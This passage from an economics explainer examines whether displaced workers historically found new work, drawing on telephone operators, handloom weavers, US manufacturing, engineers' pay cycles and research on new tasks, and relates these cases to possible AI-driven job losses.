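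Those still working were also about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. Feigenbaum and Gross scored each occupation based on the median earnings of women who did it in 1940. In cities without dial, former and current operators who were still working held occupations that paid about 8% more than those of their matched neighbours. In cities that switched, the advantage was only about 2%. The dial therefore lowered the pay of their occupations by roughly 5% relative to operators elsewhere. The article's text describes this as a 5% fall while other operators' scores rose by 8%, but the regressions compare women at the end of the decade and do not measure changes in anyone's pay over it.

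The score also leaves out pay differences within an occupation. A woman of 35 who started again as a junior typist would count as earning the typical typist's pay, even if she earned much less, so her true loss could be larger than the score indicates.

A survey published by the Women's Bureau of the US Department of Labor in 1933 covered 78 operators in two cities who had been replaced by dial telephones. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were back with the telephone company, some in other cities, and 33 worked in other industries. Ten of these were in shops, eight in clerical jobs, seven at private switchboards and four in factories, and the rest included waitresses, nurses and beauticians. The other 27 women, more than a third of the total, had no job listed. Many of those who found work had been unemployed first and then earned less than before.

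The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many of the 27 would have stopped working anyway. According to the survey, telephone companies gave the operators some help by asking local businesses to find jobs for them.

### Where the replacement jobs came from

Young women's employment could have held up for several reasons other than new demand for their work, and Feigenbaum and Gross considered the main ones.

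- **Lower pay.** Employers might have hired more women because they had become cheaper. The wage data give no sign of this, but they are too imprecise to exclude it.
- **Pushing others out.** Young white women might have taken jobs from older women, immigrants or Black women. Their share of secretarial, restaurant and similar jobs did not rise, which suggests that these occupations grew as a whole.
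- **Jobs created by the dial itself.** The new equipment needed technicians, but nearly all of them were men. Young women did not gain other jobs in the telephone industry or at private switchboards.
- **Cheaper telephone service.** Lower prices could have helped other businesses expand. In fact telephone rates usually rose after a switch, and dialling saved less than an hour and a half a year per business telephone. As with the supermarket kiosks, customers now did some of the work themselves.
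- **Other new technology.** Electricity and motor vehicles were spreading at the same time. But the numbers of electricians, mechanics and lorry drivers did not change when a city switched to dial.

Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that demand for young women grew elsewhere, probably because employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. For example, a doctor who wanted someone to take notes might have been unable to find a stenographer while the telephone company was hiring so many young women. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs after cities switched to dial telephones was in local industries that had not employed secretaries by 1900. Job titles such as "medical stenographer" appeared in this period.

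This is reasonable evidence for part of the replacement. But few industries in a small city would have had a typist in 1900, so this measure would count a lot of ordinary growth in office work as new. Restaurant work accounted for more of the replacement than secretarial work did, and Feigenbaum and Gross found no similar spread of restaurant work into new industries. Restaurants may simply have wanted more waitresses, or have hired more because wages fell slightly. The case for new demand depends largely on ruling out other explanations, and the wage data don't rule out hiring in response to lower wages.

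Other jobs were less likely to replace lost operator jobs in cities that relied heavily on manufacturing, where most jobs went to men. In the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment fell after a switch to dial, and it fell more where the local slump was worse. Farm workers had the same problem in those years.

### How far the case generalises

Feigenbaum and Gross think their findings apply well beyond telephones. They argue that operators lost their jobs more suddenly than most workers at risk today will, so future workers should have more time to adapt. The change was sudden within each city, but the country as a whole took almost sixty years to convert. When Lawrence switched, an operator there could still look for the same job in Lowell. If AI takes over an accountant's work, it could do so in every city at about the same time.

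Nationally, the number of operators in the telephone industry rose from 135,000 in 1920 to 182,000 in 1930, because telephone use was growing so fast, then fell to 153,000 in 1940. According to ETHW's *Telephone Operators*, AT&T's total peaked in the late 1940s at more than 350,000. But the job passed to older women. Young, white, American-born women made up 69% of operators in the industry in 1920 and 28% in 1940.

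High turnover made the transition easier. If 40% of staff leave each year and everyone is equally likely to go, a company that stops hiring shrinks by 64% in two years without dismissing anyone. AT&T needed a cut of about that size and had two or three years' notice of each switch. At 10% turnover, the same reduction would take about ten years. Many knowledge workers spend decades in one profession, so the career operators over 25 are a better guide to their prospects than the average operator.

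Many women at the time left paid work when they married, so only 41% of the whole sample, operators and neighbours together, were still working ten years later. An accountant with a mortgage who cannot find another job has fewer good alternatives to paid work than these women did.

The size of the shock also matters. The dial eliminated one occupation and about 2% of young women's jobs in a city, whereas Korinek and colleagues' most extreme scenario leaves nearly one in five cognitive workers without a job. A local economy that can absorb the first loss may not be able to absorb one ten times as large, particularly if the jobs that displaced workers would usually take are also becoming scarcer.

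Operators had unusually good alternatives. The share of American women working outside farming who had white-collar jobs rose from about 20% in 1900 to nearly 50% by 1950. Office work was expanding for reasons largely unrelated to telephones, and employers wanted to hire much the same young women that AT&T did. Black women, whom AT&T would not hire, had fewer options, so even then white operators' experience was a poor guide to how other workers would have fared.

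Finally, however cheap the automatic switch became, it could not do the secretarial and restaurant jobs that young women took instead. But secretarial work is mental work, and AI can already do a good deal of it.

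## When the supply of a skill follows demand

Young women who might once have become telephone operators could become typists with little extra training, at a time when many employers wanted typists. Premise 2 of the argument from past automation assumes that, in general, when employers want more of a skill, more people acquire it. This often happens, but it can take decades, which is too late for many of the people who lost their jobs.

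### How higher pay produces more workers

Suppose hospitals want many more people who can operate MRI scanners. At first the number of trained people is fixed, so hospitals compete for them and their pay rises. The higher pay attracts workers with similar skills, such as X-ray technicians who need only a short course. It also attracts school-leavers, who choose radiography over other subjects and graduate a few years later. As these newcomers start work, hospitals no longer have to outbid one another, and pay falls back. It usually settles somewhat above where it began, because some of the newcomers would not have chosen the job at the old pay.

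Supply elasticity is the percentage change in the number of workers offering a skill when its relative pay rises by 1%. The short-run elasticity covers only people who are already trained and working, and who could switch without retraining from scratch. The long-run elasticity also includes new workers, once they have had time to train and to replace people who retire. The short-run elasticity is high for waiting tables and close to zero for brain surgery, which nobody in another occupation can take up next month.

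The elasticity of supply determines how much extra demand raises pay and how much it raises employment. Suppose hospitals want 20% more scanner operators at the original pay, but 3% fewer for each 1% that pay rises. If the short-run elasticity is zero, pay has to rise by nearly 7% to offset the extra demand, and employment does not grow. If the long-run elasticity is 2, pay ends up 4% higher than at the start and employment 8% higher.

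When demand for a skill falls, workers who can easily switch to other work leave, fewer newcomers train for it, and pay partly recovers. If existing workers can't switch and newcomers keep arriving, pay keeps falling.

### Factories after 1900 and computers after 1980

Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024), in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, compared how American men moved into growing occupations in two periods. Between 1900 and 1940, electricity and assembly lines made manufacturing much more productive. From 1980 to 2019, information and communication technology (ICT) did the same for industries that used it heavily. The study shows how quickly workers entered occupations that gained from new technology, but it does not follow workers whom machines had displaced.

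Adão and colleagues gave each occupation an exposure score. For the early period, the score was the share of the occupation's workers in manufacturing, which put machinists and toolmakers near the top. For the later period, it depended on how much the industries employing that occupation spent on ICT, and scientists, instructors and managers scored highly. They measured how much faster pay and employment grew in more exposed occupations.

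| | Manufacturing, 1900–1940 | ICT, 1980–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative pay | Little change up to 1930 | Rose in the 1980s, drifted back after 2000 |
| Relative employment | Rose quickly, already higher by 1920 | No clear rise until after 2000 |
| Extra employment growth over the whole period, per standard deviation of exposure | About 20% | About 10% |
| Response of men aged 16–29 compared with men aged 30–64 | 21% larger | 124% larger |

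(The article's text gives the employment gains as 0.2% and 0.1%, but they are changes in logarithms, where 0.1 means about 10%.)

In the ICT period, pay in the exposed occupations rose well before employment did. Employers wanted these workers in the 1980s but could not get many more of them for about two decades. If firms had simply been slow to adopt computers, demand for these workers would have grown slowly, and pay and employment would have risen with it. The evidence on pay is weaker for the early period. Adão and colleagues had no census data on wages for those years, so they used the general gap between manufacturing and other wages, which is a poor guide to pay in particular occupations.

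In the manufacturing period, older and younger men both moved quickly. In the ICT period, Adão and colleagues could not distinguish the response of older men from zero, but it may not have been zero. The response was 124% larger among younger men, which implies that the estimate for older men was a little under half the estimate for younger men. The age groups are also hard to compare because a man who was 25 in 1980 counts as older by 1990.

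Splitting workers by year of birth, as Porzio and colleagues did for farming, deals with that problem. In the ICT period, all of the relative growth of the highly exposed occupations came from differences between birth cohorts, whereas in the manufacturing period almost all of it came from changes that affected every cohort at once. The ICT-period pattern also held outside the United States. In all 17 developed countries with suitable data, ICT-intensive occupations had recently grown faster among younger workers than among older ones.

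An earlier version of the study, *Technological Transitions with Skill Heterogeneity Across Generations* (2020), found that in Germany, which has a large vocational training system, the number of young trainees grew faster in occupations more exposed to ICT, by about as much as young people's employment did. So young people seem to have got these jobs by training for them.

### Why skill distance makes the difference

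Adão and colleagues attribute the contrast mainly to skill distance, which is how much the tasks of a growing occupation differ from those that workers elsewhere already know how to do. They described each occupation by its mix of manual, routine and cognitive tasks, and measured the distance between two occupations as

distance = sum over the three kinds of task of *a* × log(*a* / *b*),

where *a* is the share of that kind of task in one occupation and *b* its share in the other. Two occupations with the same mix have a distance of zero. To take invented figures, suppose a labourer's work is 60% manual, 30% routine and 10% cognitive. A machinist whose mix is 50, 40 and 10 is at a distance of about 0.02 from the labourer. A manager whose mix is 10, 20 and 70 is at a distance of about 1.1.

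On this measure, the occupations that gained most from manufacturing technology were close to the rest of the economy, while those that gained most from ICT were much further away. But the measure is coarse, because it describes each job by only three kinds of task. There is also no comprehensive record of what jobs involved in 1900, so Adão and colleagues used modern task data for both periods and assumed that the ranking of occupations had stayed much the same.

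Their model connects distance to speed. Firms can produce in a high-tech or a low-tech way, and workers differ in how productive they are at each. At any moment, people work wherever they earn more. They choose their skills only once, at the start of working life, by considering the pay they can expect over a whole career. Each generation's supply to the high-tech work then changes according to

change in supply = *η* × change in current relative pay + *ψ* × change in lifetime relative pay expected at entry.

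The first term applies to everyone at work, and *η* is the short-run elasticity. The second is fixed for life when a generation enters work. If the two kinds of work need similar skills, many people are nearly as good at one as at the other, so a small rise in high-tech pay is enough to move them and *η* is large. If the skills differ greatly, *η* is small. Incumbents then stay where they are, high-tech pay rises further, and newcomers have a stronger reason to train for high-tech work. The adjustment happens as new generations replace old ones, and in the model only one worker in 36 is replaced each year.

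The model reproduces the ICT period, including the early rise in pay, when *η* is set to zero. Someone already working when the technology arrived could expect to miss about half of the eventual shift in employment. The model reproduces the manufacturing period, when workers could expect to see nearly all of the shift, if *η* is made extremely large and nothing else is changed. The test is weaker than it sounds because these two values of *η* are at the extremes of its range. Adão and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that skill distance explains all of the difference between the two periods.

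A comparison within the ICT period avoids this problem. Among occupations equally exposed to ICT, those one standard deviation further from the rest of the economy gained less than half as much employment as the average, and their pay rose more, as one would expect if distance kept workers from entering them.

The main rival explanations also fit the evidence poorly. In 1900, joining a factory often meant leaving the countryside for a city, and people between jobs had less insurance, so it isn't clear that changing work was easier then. Schooling was cheaper, but this would have helped the young much more than the men over 30 who also moved. In German data, older and younger workers in similarly exposed occupations used computers and the internet about equally, which is evidence against the explanation that computers suit younger people better.

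The ICT period is discouraging for incumbent workers. High pay in a growing occupation was visible for about twenty years, but few older men moved into it. New entrants to the labor market did respond, but many arrived after the pay advantage had started to shrink.

### Engineers and the cobweb

Newcomers can also respond too strongly. In *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976), the labour economist Richard Freeman attributed swings in the American market for engineers from 1948 to 1972 to the years it takes to train them. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) illustrates the idea with the founding of NASA in 1958. Demand for engineers jumps, but no extra ones can graduate for about four years, so pay jumps too and employers complain of a shortage. Students see the high pay and enrol.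 When they all graduate at once, pay drops and people start to talk of a glut. Enrolment falls, and four years later engineers are scarce again.

Suppose that 70,000 engineers earn $60,000 each until demand rises. After the rise, pay in thousands of dollars is 160 − *q*, where *q* is the number of engineers in thousands. Students assume that current pay will last, so *q* in the next period is 40 + 0.5 × current pay.

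| Period | Engineers (thousands) | Pay (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Just after demand rises | 70 | 90 |
| One period later | 85 | 75 |
| Two periods later | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| Three periods later | 81.25 | 78.75 |
| In the end | 80 | 80 |

Pay alternately overshoots and undershoots 80 before settling there. Each swing is half the size of the one before, because every extra $1,000 of pay brings in 500 more engineers, who lower the next period's pay by $500. If every extra $1,000 brought in 1,000 engineers, the swings would never die down. On a graph of supply and demand, the path spirals inwards like a cobweb.

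The students who enrolled when pay was $90,000 graduated into pay of $75,000. They were right that engineering would pay more than before the shock, but they overestimated how much more. The example exaggerates the swings because it lets the whole profession adjust in each period. A real graduating class is small compared with the number of engineers already working.

There is good evidence that students respond to pay. A Virginia Tech thesis, *Engineering undergraduate enrollment and the engineering labor market*, repeated Freeman's analysis and extended it to 1986. Engineers' starting salaries relative to other graduates' incomes, along with spending on research and development, were important influences on how many freshmen chose engineering.

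Economists disagree about whether students are as short-sighted as the cobweb model requires. A student who understood the example would expect pay of $90,000 to attract many others. If everyone expected $80,000 instead, 80,000 people would become engineers, pay would be $80,000, and there would be no cycle. In *The Engineering Labor Market*, Ryoo and Rosen (2004) built a model in which students look ahead like this, and found that it fits the American data reasonably well. They still found enrolment remarkably sensitive to career prospects.

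The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* describes earlier work on the model in which Ryoo and Rosen compared assumptions about what students base their decisions on, including current pay alone, past pay and estimates of future pay. They concluded that students look ahead, which makes supply less volatile than in the cobweb model. For example, students are less likely to enrol in engineering schools when they see that the schools are already full. Ryoo and Rosen infer that governments should not subsidise technical training ahead of demand unless they can forecast the market better than the people in it.

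But the value of looking ahead depends on how accurate the forecast is. When Ryoo and Rosen presented the work at a workshop, others pointed out that turning points in demand show up in the data only years after they happen. A student can find out roughly how many classmates will be competing for the same jobs much more easily than whether a machine will be doing those jobs by graduation.

Employers can also find more engineers without waiting for new students to graduate. The National Academy of Engineering notes that since 1990 skilled foreign workers on temporary visas have been able to fill gaps within about a year, which makes the swings shorter and smaller. Kuehn and Salzman (2018) report in *The Engineering Labor Market* that only 38% of people with a bachelor's degree in engineering worked as engineers in 2013. In principle, higher pay could bring some of the others back without four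 more years of study.

### Six conditions

Each step in this process can fail. The supply of a skill follows demand only if:

1. people can see a pay signal;
2. the skill is within their reach;
3. they can find and afford a training place;
4. they are free to move to the new work;
5. the extra pay outlasts the training;
6. there is growing work to go to.

Pay does not signal a shortage when it stays flat or when people outside the field do not hear that it has risen. A hospital with a fixed pay scale may leave posts empty for years without offering more, so school-leavers have no reason to notice the shortage. The National Academies report lists poor information and rigid wages as reasons why scientists and engineers may be slow to change fields.

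Higher pay also can't draw people into an occupation if they can't get the training or employers won't hire them. A nursing school with 100 places produces at most 100 nurses a year, however well nursing pays. Farm children with no high school nearby couldn't respond to higher pay either, nor could Black women whom AT&T would not hire as operators.

The fifth condition is that pay, which normally falls as newcomers arrive, falls slowly enough to repay their training. *From Mainframes to Machine Learning* (Agrawal, Kim and Tambe, 2026) compares job postings with workers' résumés to measure the gap between the skills firms want and those workers have. The gap is wide when firms first adopt a technology, narrows as firms and workers adjust, and widens again when the technology is old and few people still know it. The paper measures skills rather than pay, but the pay premium for a skill would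 probably shrink as the gap narrows. If so, people who train early have the best chance of earning it.

The first five conditions concern supply. The sixth concerns demand, and it is the one that failed for American farm workers in the Depression.

The conditions matter differently to new entrants and existing workers. A school-leaver has to learn an occupation from scratch anyway, so skill distance matters less to her than the cost of a course. For a forty-year-old accountant, skill distance may determine whether a move is realistic. Even if all six conditions hold, they ensure only that workers move to where employers want them. They do not keep pay high, because pay falls as workers arrive.

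In an interview with the Richmond Fed (2026), Erik Hurst, an economist at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, described the tractor, which displaced farm workers, as a robot. Chicago Booth's *Industrial Revolution to AI* sets out four questions that Hurst asks about any new technology. He asks whether it complements workers or substitutes for them, whether the skills of displaced workers transfer elsewhere, what keeps those workers from moving into growing sectors, and how fast the change is.

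Hurst's question about skill transfer is the second condition, and the question about obstacles covers training, relocation and other difficulties of moving. The question about complements comes before all six conditions because workers who become more valuable with a technology may not have to move. However, Hurst calls a technology a complement if it makes workers more productive, and a tool that doubles an architect's output can still reduce demand for architects if clients do not want twice as many buildings.

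Speed is the most useful addition. As with the telephone operators, normal departures can absorb a slow decline. But if one worker in 36 retires each year, retirements absorb only about a one-quarter fall in demand over ten years. If demand halves over that time, about a quarter of the original workforce has to find other work, so it matters a great deal whether their skills transfer. Hurst's list leaves out whether pay gives a clear signal and whether the premium lasts. Hurst more or less takes growing sectors for granted in the list, but not when discussing American manufacturing.

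### Handloom weavers

The British handloom weavers are the best-known case of workers who did not adjust, but at first the supply of weavers followed demand closely. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of labour. By about 1795, machines had reduced this to 300 hours. Yarn became cheap and plentiful, which raised demand for weavers. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) describes weaving as easy to learn, cheap to start and possible to do at home. Thousands of people took it up, including many former spinners. The number of handloom weavers in the cotton industry rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 184,000 in 1806. In the best years, they earned two or three times as much as a labourer, according to *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2016).

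Weavers' average pay then fell from 240 old pence (£1) a week in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830. These are estimates, because weavers were paid by the piece and probably worked longer hours as the rates fell. According to evidence given to Parliament, a weaver's weekly earnings could buy an average of 281 lb of basic foods around 1800, but only 103 lb around 1820. Yet the number of weavers kept rising, to 240,000 in 1820, and was still about that high in the early 1830s.

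Power looms explain the later fall in weavers' pay better than the early fall. Britain had only 2,400 of them in 1813 and about 14,000 in 1820, when each was roughly as fast as a good hand weaver. Even with longer factory hours, they could have done only a small fraction of the work of 240,000 hand weavers. Newcomers were still crowding into weaving, which probably accounts for some of the early fall in pay. By 1833 there were at least 100,000 power looms, each several times as fast as a handloom.

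The weavers mainly lacked other growing work to move into. Acemoglu and Johnson find no other booming sector at the time, least of all in Lancashire, where most of the weavers lived. Between 1806 and 1820, cotton factories added about 36,000 jobs, while the number of handloom weavers grew by 56,000. Spinning, the most closely related work, was already largely mechanised. The new weaving jobs in factories went mostly to women and paid well below what hand weavers had been used to.

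The historian David Landes put more weight on the weavers' preferences, arguing that they stayed at home because they valued their independence more than the higher pay that came with factory discipline. By 1820 a factory worker earned about a quarter more than a handloom weaver, so some weavers may have made that choice. But the factories had far too few jobs for all of them.

Lack of other work explains less fully why hand weavers stayed at their looms in later decades. Factory employment in the cotton districts grew quickly from the 1820s, and Allen finds that the real earnings of Lancashire building labourers rose steadily, reaching three to four times those of hand weavers by mid-century. A gap that large suggests that something else was by then keeping the remaining weavers in the trade, perhaps age, distance or the attachment to independence that Landes describes.

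The fifth condition also failed for people who took up weaving during the boom. The pay signal was clear and the training was quick, but the premium was gone within about fifteen years. Allen argues that the high pay helped bring about the power loom. Early power looms were slow and worth buying only because hand weavers had become so expensive. Allen calculates that, at weavers' actual earnings, a power loom used with the best preparatory machinery had to pass the shuttle about 38 times a minute to give a 15% return. If weavers had earned no more than labourers, it would have needed about 64 passes a minute, a speed power looms did not reach until 1822. High pay for a scarce skill attracts people to it, but also makes it more profitable to build a machine that replaces them.

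### American manufacturing after 2000

American manufacturing employment peaked in 1979 and had fallen only 12% by 2000, according to RealClearPolicy's *New Perspectives on the Decline of US Manufacturing Jobs* (2018). It then fell by a third in ten years, from 17.3 million in 2000 to 5.7 million fewer in 2010, according to official figures quoted in EconoTimes' *Essays Weigh AI’s Job Risks Against Worker Support and Creative Uses* (2026).

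Automation was only one cause of the decline in US manufacturing employment. In *New Perspectives on the Decline of US Manufacturing Employment*, Fort, Pierce and Schott (2018) found support for both trade and technology as explanations, but had difficulty working out how much each contributed. The cause matters less to whether workers can move into other work, since a machinist needs a new job whether the old one was lost to a robot or a foreign factory.

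Many manufacturing workers who lost their jobs did not find another. *The Transformation of Manufacturing and the Decline in U.S. Employment* (Charles, Hurst and Schwartz, 2018) reports that men aged 21 to 55 worked 185 fewer hours a year in 2016 than in 2000, a fall of 9.5%. The share of these men in work fell by 4.6 percentage points between 2000 and 2017. A research brief from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago compares the lost hours to those lost in the 1982 recession, but hours normally recover after a recession.

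These national figures could have several causes, so Charles and colleagues also compared local areas. They found large and persistent falls in employment rates, hours and wages where manufacturing declined more in the 2000s. They conclude that manufacturing's decline was a substantial cause of the national fall in employment, particularly among less educated workers of prime working age.

Unlike the weavers, these workers lived in an economy where other employment was growing. RealClearPolicy describes a steady rise in jobs outside manufacturing over the whole post-war period. There was also a pay signal, since pay in ICT-intensive occupations had risen in the 1980s. The second condition most clearly failed, because few of the growing industries needed the skills that laid-off factory workers already had. According to Hurst, as reported by Chicago Booth, about 2 million men dropped out of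 the workforce because no adjacent industry could absorb them.

Engineering employment supports this reading. Kuehn and Salzman report that manufacturers employed almost exactly as many engineers in 2010 as in 1980, about 1.07 million, while their total workforce shrank by more than a quarter and their output grew by almost 80%. Manufacturers still needed skills, but mostly not those of the people they were letting go. For the same reason, Charles and colleagues expect policies that promote manufacturing to do little for less educated workers.

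Skill distance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Many jobs in shops, kitchens and warehouses need little training, and a former machinist could have done them, but they may have paid too little or been too far away. Charles and colleagues discuss moves between regions, switches between sectors, and public and private financial support as possible influences on how hard a local decline hit. If workers could not afford to leave a declining town, for example, the fourth condition also failed.

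Early in the twentieth century, older men moved into manufacturing occupations with little difficulty. About half of American men in the labour force in 1900 were farmers, farm workers or general labourers, so factory work was close to what many of them already did. By 2000, much of the growth was in jobs that resembled factory work far less, so an experienced machinist moving into one faced a bigger change than a farmhand who had joined a factory a century earlier.

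## Where new demand for workers came from

Retraining helps displaced workers only if some other kind of work is growing. In the past, that growth had three main sources. Automated industries cut their prices and sold more, customers spent the savings on other things, and new kinds of work appeared.

### Selling more of a cheaper product

Suppose new software lets accountants prepare a tax return in half the time, and competition between firms halves the price. If customers order no more returns than before, firms need half as many accountants. If customers order twice as many returns, firms need the same number of accountants as before.

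The price elasticity of demand, *e*, is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If *e* is constant and the price halves, sales grow by a factor of 2^*e*. Each sale now takes half as much labour, so employment changes by a factor of

2^*e* / 2 = 2^(*e* − 1).

Employment rises by 41% if *e* is 1.5, stays the same if *e* is 1, and falls by 29% if *e* is 0.5.

Labour is rarely the only cost, though. If wages make up half of the price, halving the labour per unit lowers the price by only a quarter, and *e* has to be about 2.4 to keep employment steady. If a firm has no competitors and keeps its price the same, its sales do not grow.

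Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, found that the same American industries first gained and later lost jobs as they automated. Output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills hired many more people. Steel and car manufacturing also added jobs for decades while machines were replacing labour. Employment later fell in all three industries. Between 1958 and 2011, the number of production workers fell from over 300,000 to 16,000 in the mills that wove cotton and synthetic cloth, and from over 500,000 to 100,000 in steel. Imports caused some of these losses, but Bessen attributes most of the decline in manufacturing jobs since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

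Bessen's rough estimates of the price elasticity fell far below 1 in all three industries.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Lower prices eventually did little to raise demand for cloth, probably because people had enough. Bessen writes in *Automation and jobs* that the average adult in the early 1800s had one set of clothing. Cheaper cloth let people buy a second and a third. By the middle of the twentieth century most people had full closets, and when prices fell further they bought only a little more cloth, for things like curtains and upholstery.

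Bessen models this by ranking the uses of a product by how much they are worth to the buyer. Suppose cloth has 100 uses, worth $1, $2 and so on up to $100. At a price of $80, customers buy cloth for the 20 uses worth more than that, and spend $1,600. At $50 they buy 50 pieces and spend $2,500. At $20 they buy 80 pieces and spend $1,600 again, and at $5 they spend $475. If wages are the only cost and the wage rate does not change, employment moves in proportion to spending, so it rises and then falls as cloth gets cheaper.

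The model's very close fit to the history of all three industries is limited evidence for it. Bessen assumed a spread of values for which the elasticity has to fall as the price does, and almost any smooth curve will fit data that change slowly in one direction. The underlying figures are more persuasive. Productivity in each industry grew at a fairly steady rate throughout, while consumption growth slowed.

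On this account, the elasticity of demand determines whether automation adds or removes jobs in an industry, and the speed of automation determines only how quickly. That qualifies Hurst's emphasis on speed. Where many potential customers have gone without a service, faster automation means faster hiring. Legal advice may be such a market, since many people who want it can't afford it, but tax preparation probably isn't, because a household needs only one return a year. Very fast automation could, however, saturate a market within a few years, which is one reason Bessen limits the analysis to the next ten or twenty years.

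Extra sales create jobs only while people still do part of the work. If a machine does the whole job, sales can grow without anyone being hired. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation.

An industry can also grow while its original workers become worse off. British cloth production expanded enormously after mills adopted the power loom, but hand weavers' pay collapsed.

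### Spending the savings on something else

When the elasticity is below 1, customers spend less in total on the cheaper product and have money left for other things. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) gives the example of corn. An American farmer now gets about 10 cents a pound for corn, while corn chips cost about $4 a pound. Most of the difference pays for transport, processing, packaging and retailing, which still take a lot of human labour.

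Over the long run, spending and jobs have moved from farming to manufacturing and then to services. Economists have two main explanations for the shift to services. One is that people may buy more services because they are richer. The other, known as Baumol's cost disease, is that services may take up more of people's spending because they have become relatively expensive. For example, a haircut takes a barber about as long as it did in 1950, while a television takes far less labour to make, so haircuts become more expensive relative to televisions, and few people give up haircuts.

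AI could make many services cheaper, which could reverse the shift to services if high relative prices caused it. If rising incomes were the cause, people would keep buying more services as they got richer.

In *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020) tried to separate the two explanations using data from 39 countries since the Second World War. They measured how the number of workers in services and farming, relative to manufacturing, varied with relative prices and real income. They also found that when the average American household spends 10% more in total, it spends about 4% more on food, 8% more on manufactured goods and 12% more on services.

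Within countries, rising income accounted for 98% of the shift between farming and manufacturing that the model predicts, and at least 73% of the shift between manufacturing and services. Demand did not level off as people got richer, and the pattern was similar for households above and below the median income and for households in India and the United States. This suggests that demand for services as a whole is not about to level off as demand for cotton cloth did, although demand for particular services might.

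These percentages describe only the changes that the model can explain. The model accounts for 29% of the variation that remains after removing each country's average employment shares, about twice as much as two rival models. Relative prices also mattered more in the richer countries, where they accounted for 36% of the predicted shift between manufacturing and services. The economist Timo Boppart had earlier found that income and prices contributed about equally in the United States. Comin and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to Boppart's assumption that demand for services responds less and less to price as the economy grows.

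Bessen, by contrast, thinks economists have paid too little attention to prices. From 1810 to 2011, American income per head rose thirtyfold, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than 800-fold. Both views can be right, because the price of a single product can fall a thousandfold and reshape one industry, while the average price of services relative to goods changes much less. Falling prices are also a large part of why incomes rose.

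Comin and colleagues count workers in whole sectors, so their data do not show whether the people who lost jobs got the new ones.

### New tasks

People can also find work in tasks that did not exist before. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) models how this interacts with automation by ranking an industry's tasks from those best suited to machines to those best suited to people. Machines do the tasks up to a point *I*, and people do the rest, up to a point *N*. Automation raises *I*, which leaves people with fewer tasks, while the invention of new tasks raises *N* and gives them more.

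Automation raises value added, because firms replace labour with something cheaper, but it lowers the labour share. Suppose an industry adds $100 million of value and pays $60 million in wages. If automation raises value added to $110 million and lowers the labour share from 60% to 50%, total wages fall to $55 million. Value added would have to reach $120 million to keep total wages at $60 million. New tasks raise both value added and the labour share, so they always increase demand for labour.

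This is why Acemoglu and Restrepo worry more about so-so automation, such as poor automated customer service, than about brilliant machines. AI Frontiers similarly concludes that workers should hope AI is far better than people at the tasks it takes over.

Bessen objects that productivity in textiles and steel grew about as quickly while those industries were losing jobs as while they were gaining them. This is a good argument against using productivity growth to predict employment in one industry. It is weaker for the economy as a whole, where money saved on steel can be spent on other things and create jobs elsewhere.

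American farming in the nineteenth century shows both forces. Between about 1850 and 1870, as horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread, the labour share in agriculture fell from 33% to 17%. Over the same period, production moved towards industry, which used more labour for each dollar of output. The labour share in industry also rose, from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890, which Acemoglu and Restrepo interpret as a sign of new tasks in factories and later in offices.

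Acemoglu and Restrepo then applied the framework to the United States since the Second World War. Nobody records tasks directly, so they inferred changes in tasks from changes in each industry's labour share. After removing the part of each change that the relative costs of labour and capital could explain, they counted a remaining fall as displacement and a remaining rise as reinstatement.

| Average change per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
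|---|---|---|
| Effect of productivity growth on labour demand | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Effect of displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Effect of reinstatement | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Total wages per head of population | +2.5% | +1.33% |

In the forty years to 1987, reinstatement almost exactly offset displacement. Over the next thirty years it fell short, and the gap reduced demand for labour by about 10%. Annual growth in total wages fell by about 1.2 percentage points between the two periods. Weaker reinstatement accounts for only about 0.1 of those points, compared with about 0.2 for faster displacement and nearly 0.9 for slower productivity growth.

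The method also assumes competitive markets. If a company gains the power to raise its prices, profits take a larger share of its value added, and the calculation would count this as automation. However, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that their estimates correlated with other measures of automation and new tasks, so the estimates probably reflect real changes in both, at least partly.

### Counting new job titles

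In *New Frontiers* (2024), Autor, Chin and colleagues looked for new work more directly. Americans describe their jobs to the census in their own words, and clerks match each description to an index of roughly 30,000 job titles. When several people give a title that isn't in the index, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of the index up to 2018 to find added titles, and discarded those that only reworded old ones.

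The additions include "airplane designer" in 1950, "mental-health counselor" in 1970 and "cybersecurity analyst" in 2018. Titles enter the index only when enough people use them, which can be long after the work begins. Orville and Wilbur Wright each gave their occupation as "Inventor, aeroplane" in the 1910 census, and "sommelier" did not enter the index until 2010. Many new titles describe a specialty within an old trade, such as "solar photovoltaic electrician."

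Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60% of American workers in 2018 held job titles added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% among production workers. The census does not publish the number of workers under each title, so the researchers assume that if 40 of an occupation's 100 titles were new, 40% of its workers held them. New specialties may well employ fewer people than old ones, in which case the estimate is too high. The NOMIS Foundation's *What makes new work different from more work?*, which summarises later research by the same team, gives a figure of at least 18% for roles that did not exist before 1970. The different starting dates explain some of the gap, but 60% may still be too high.

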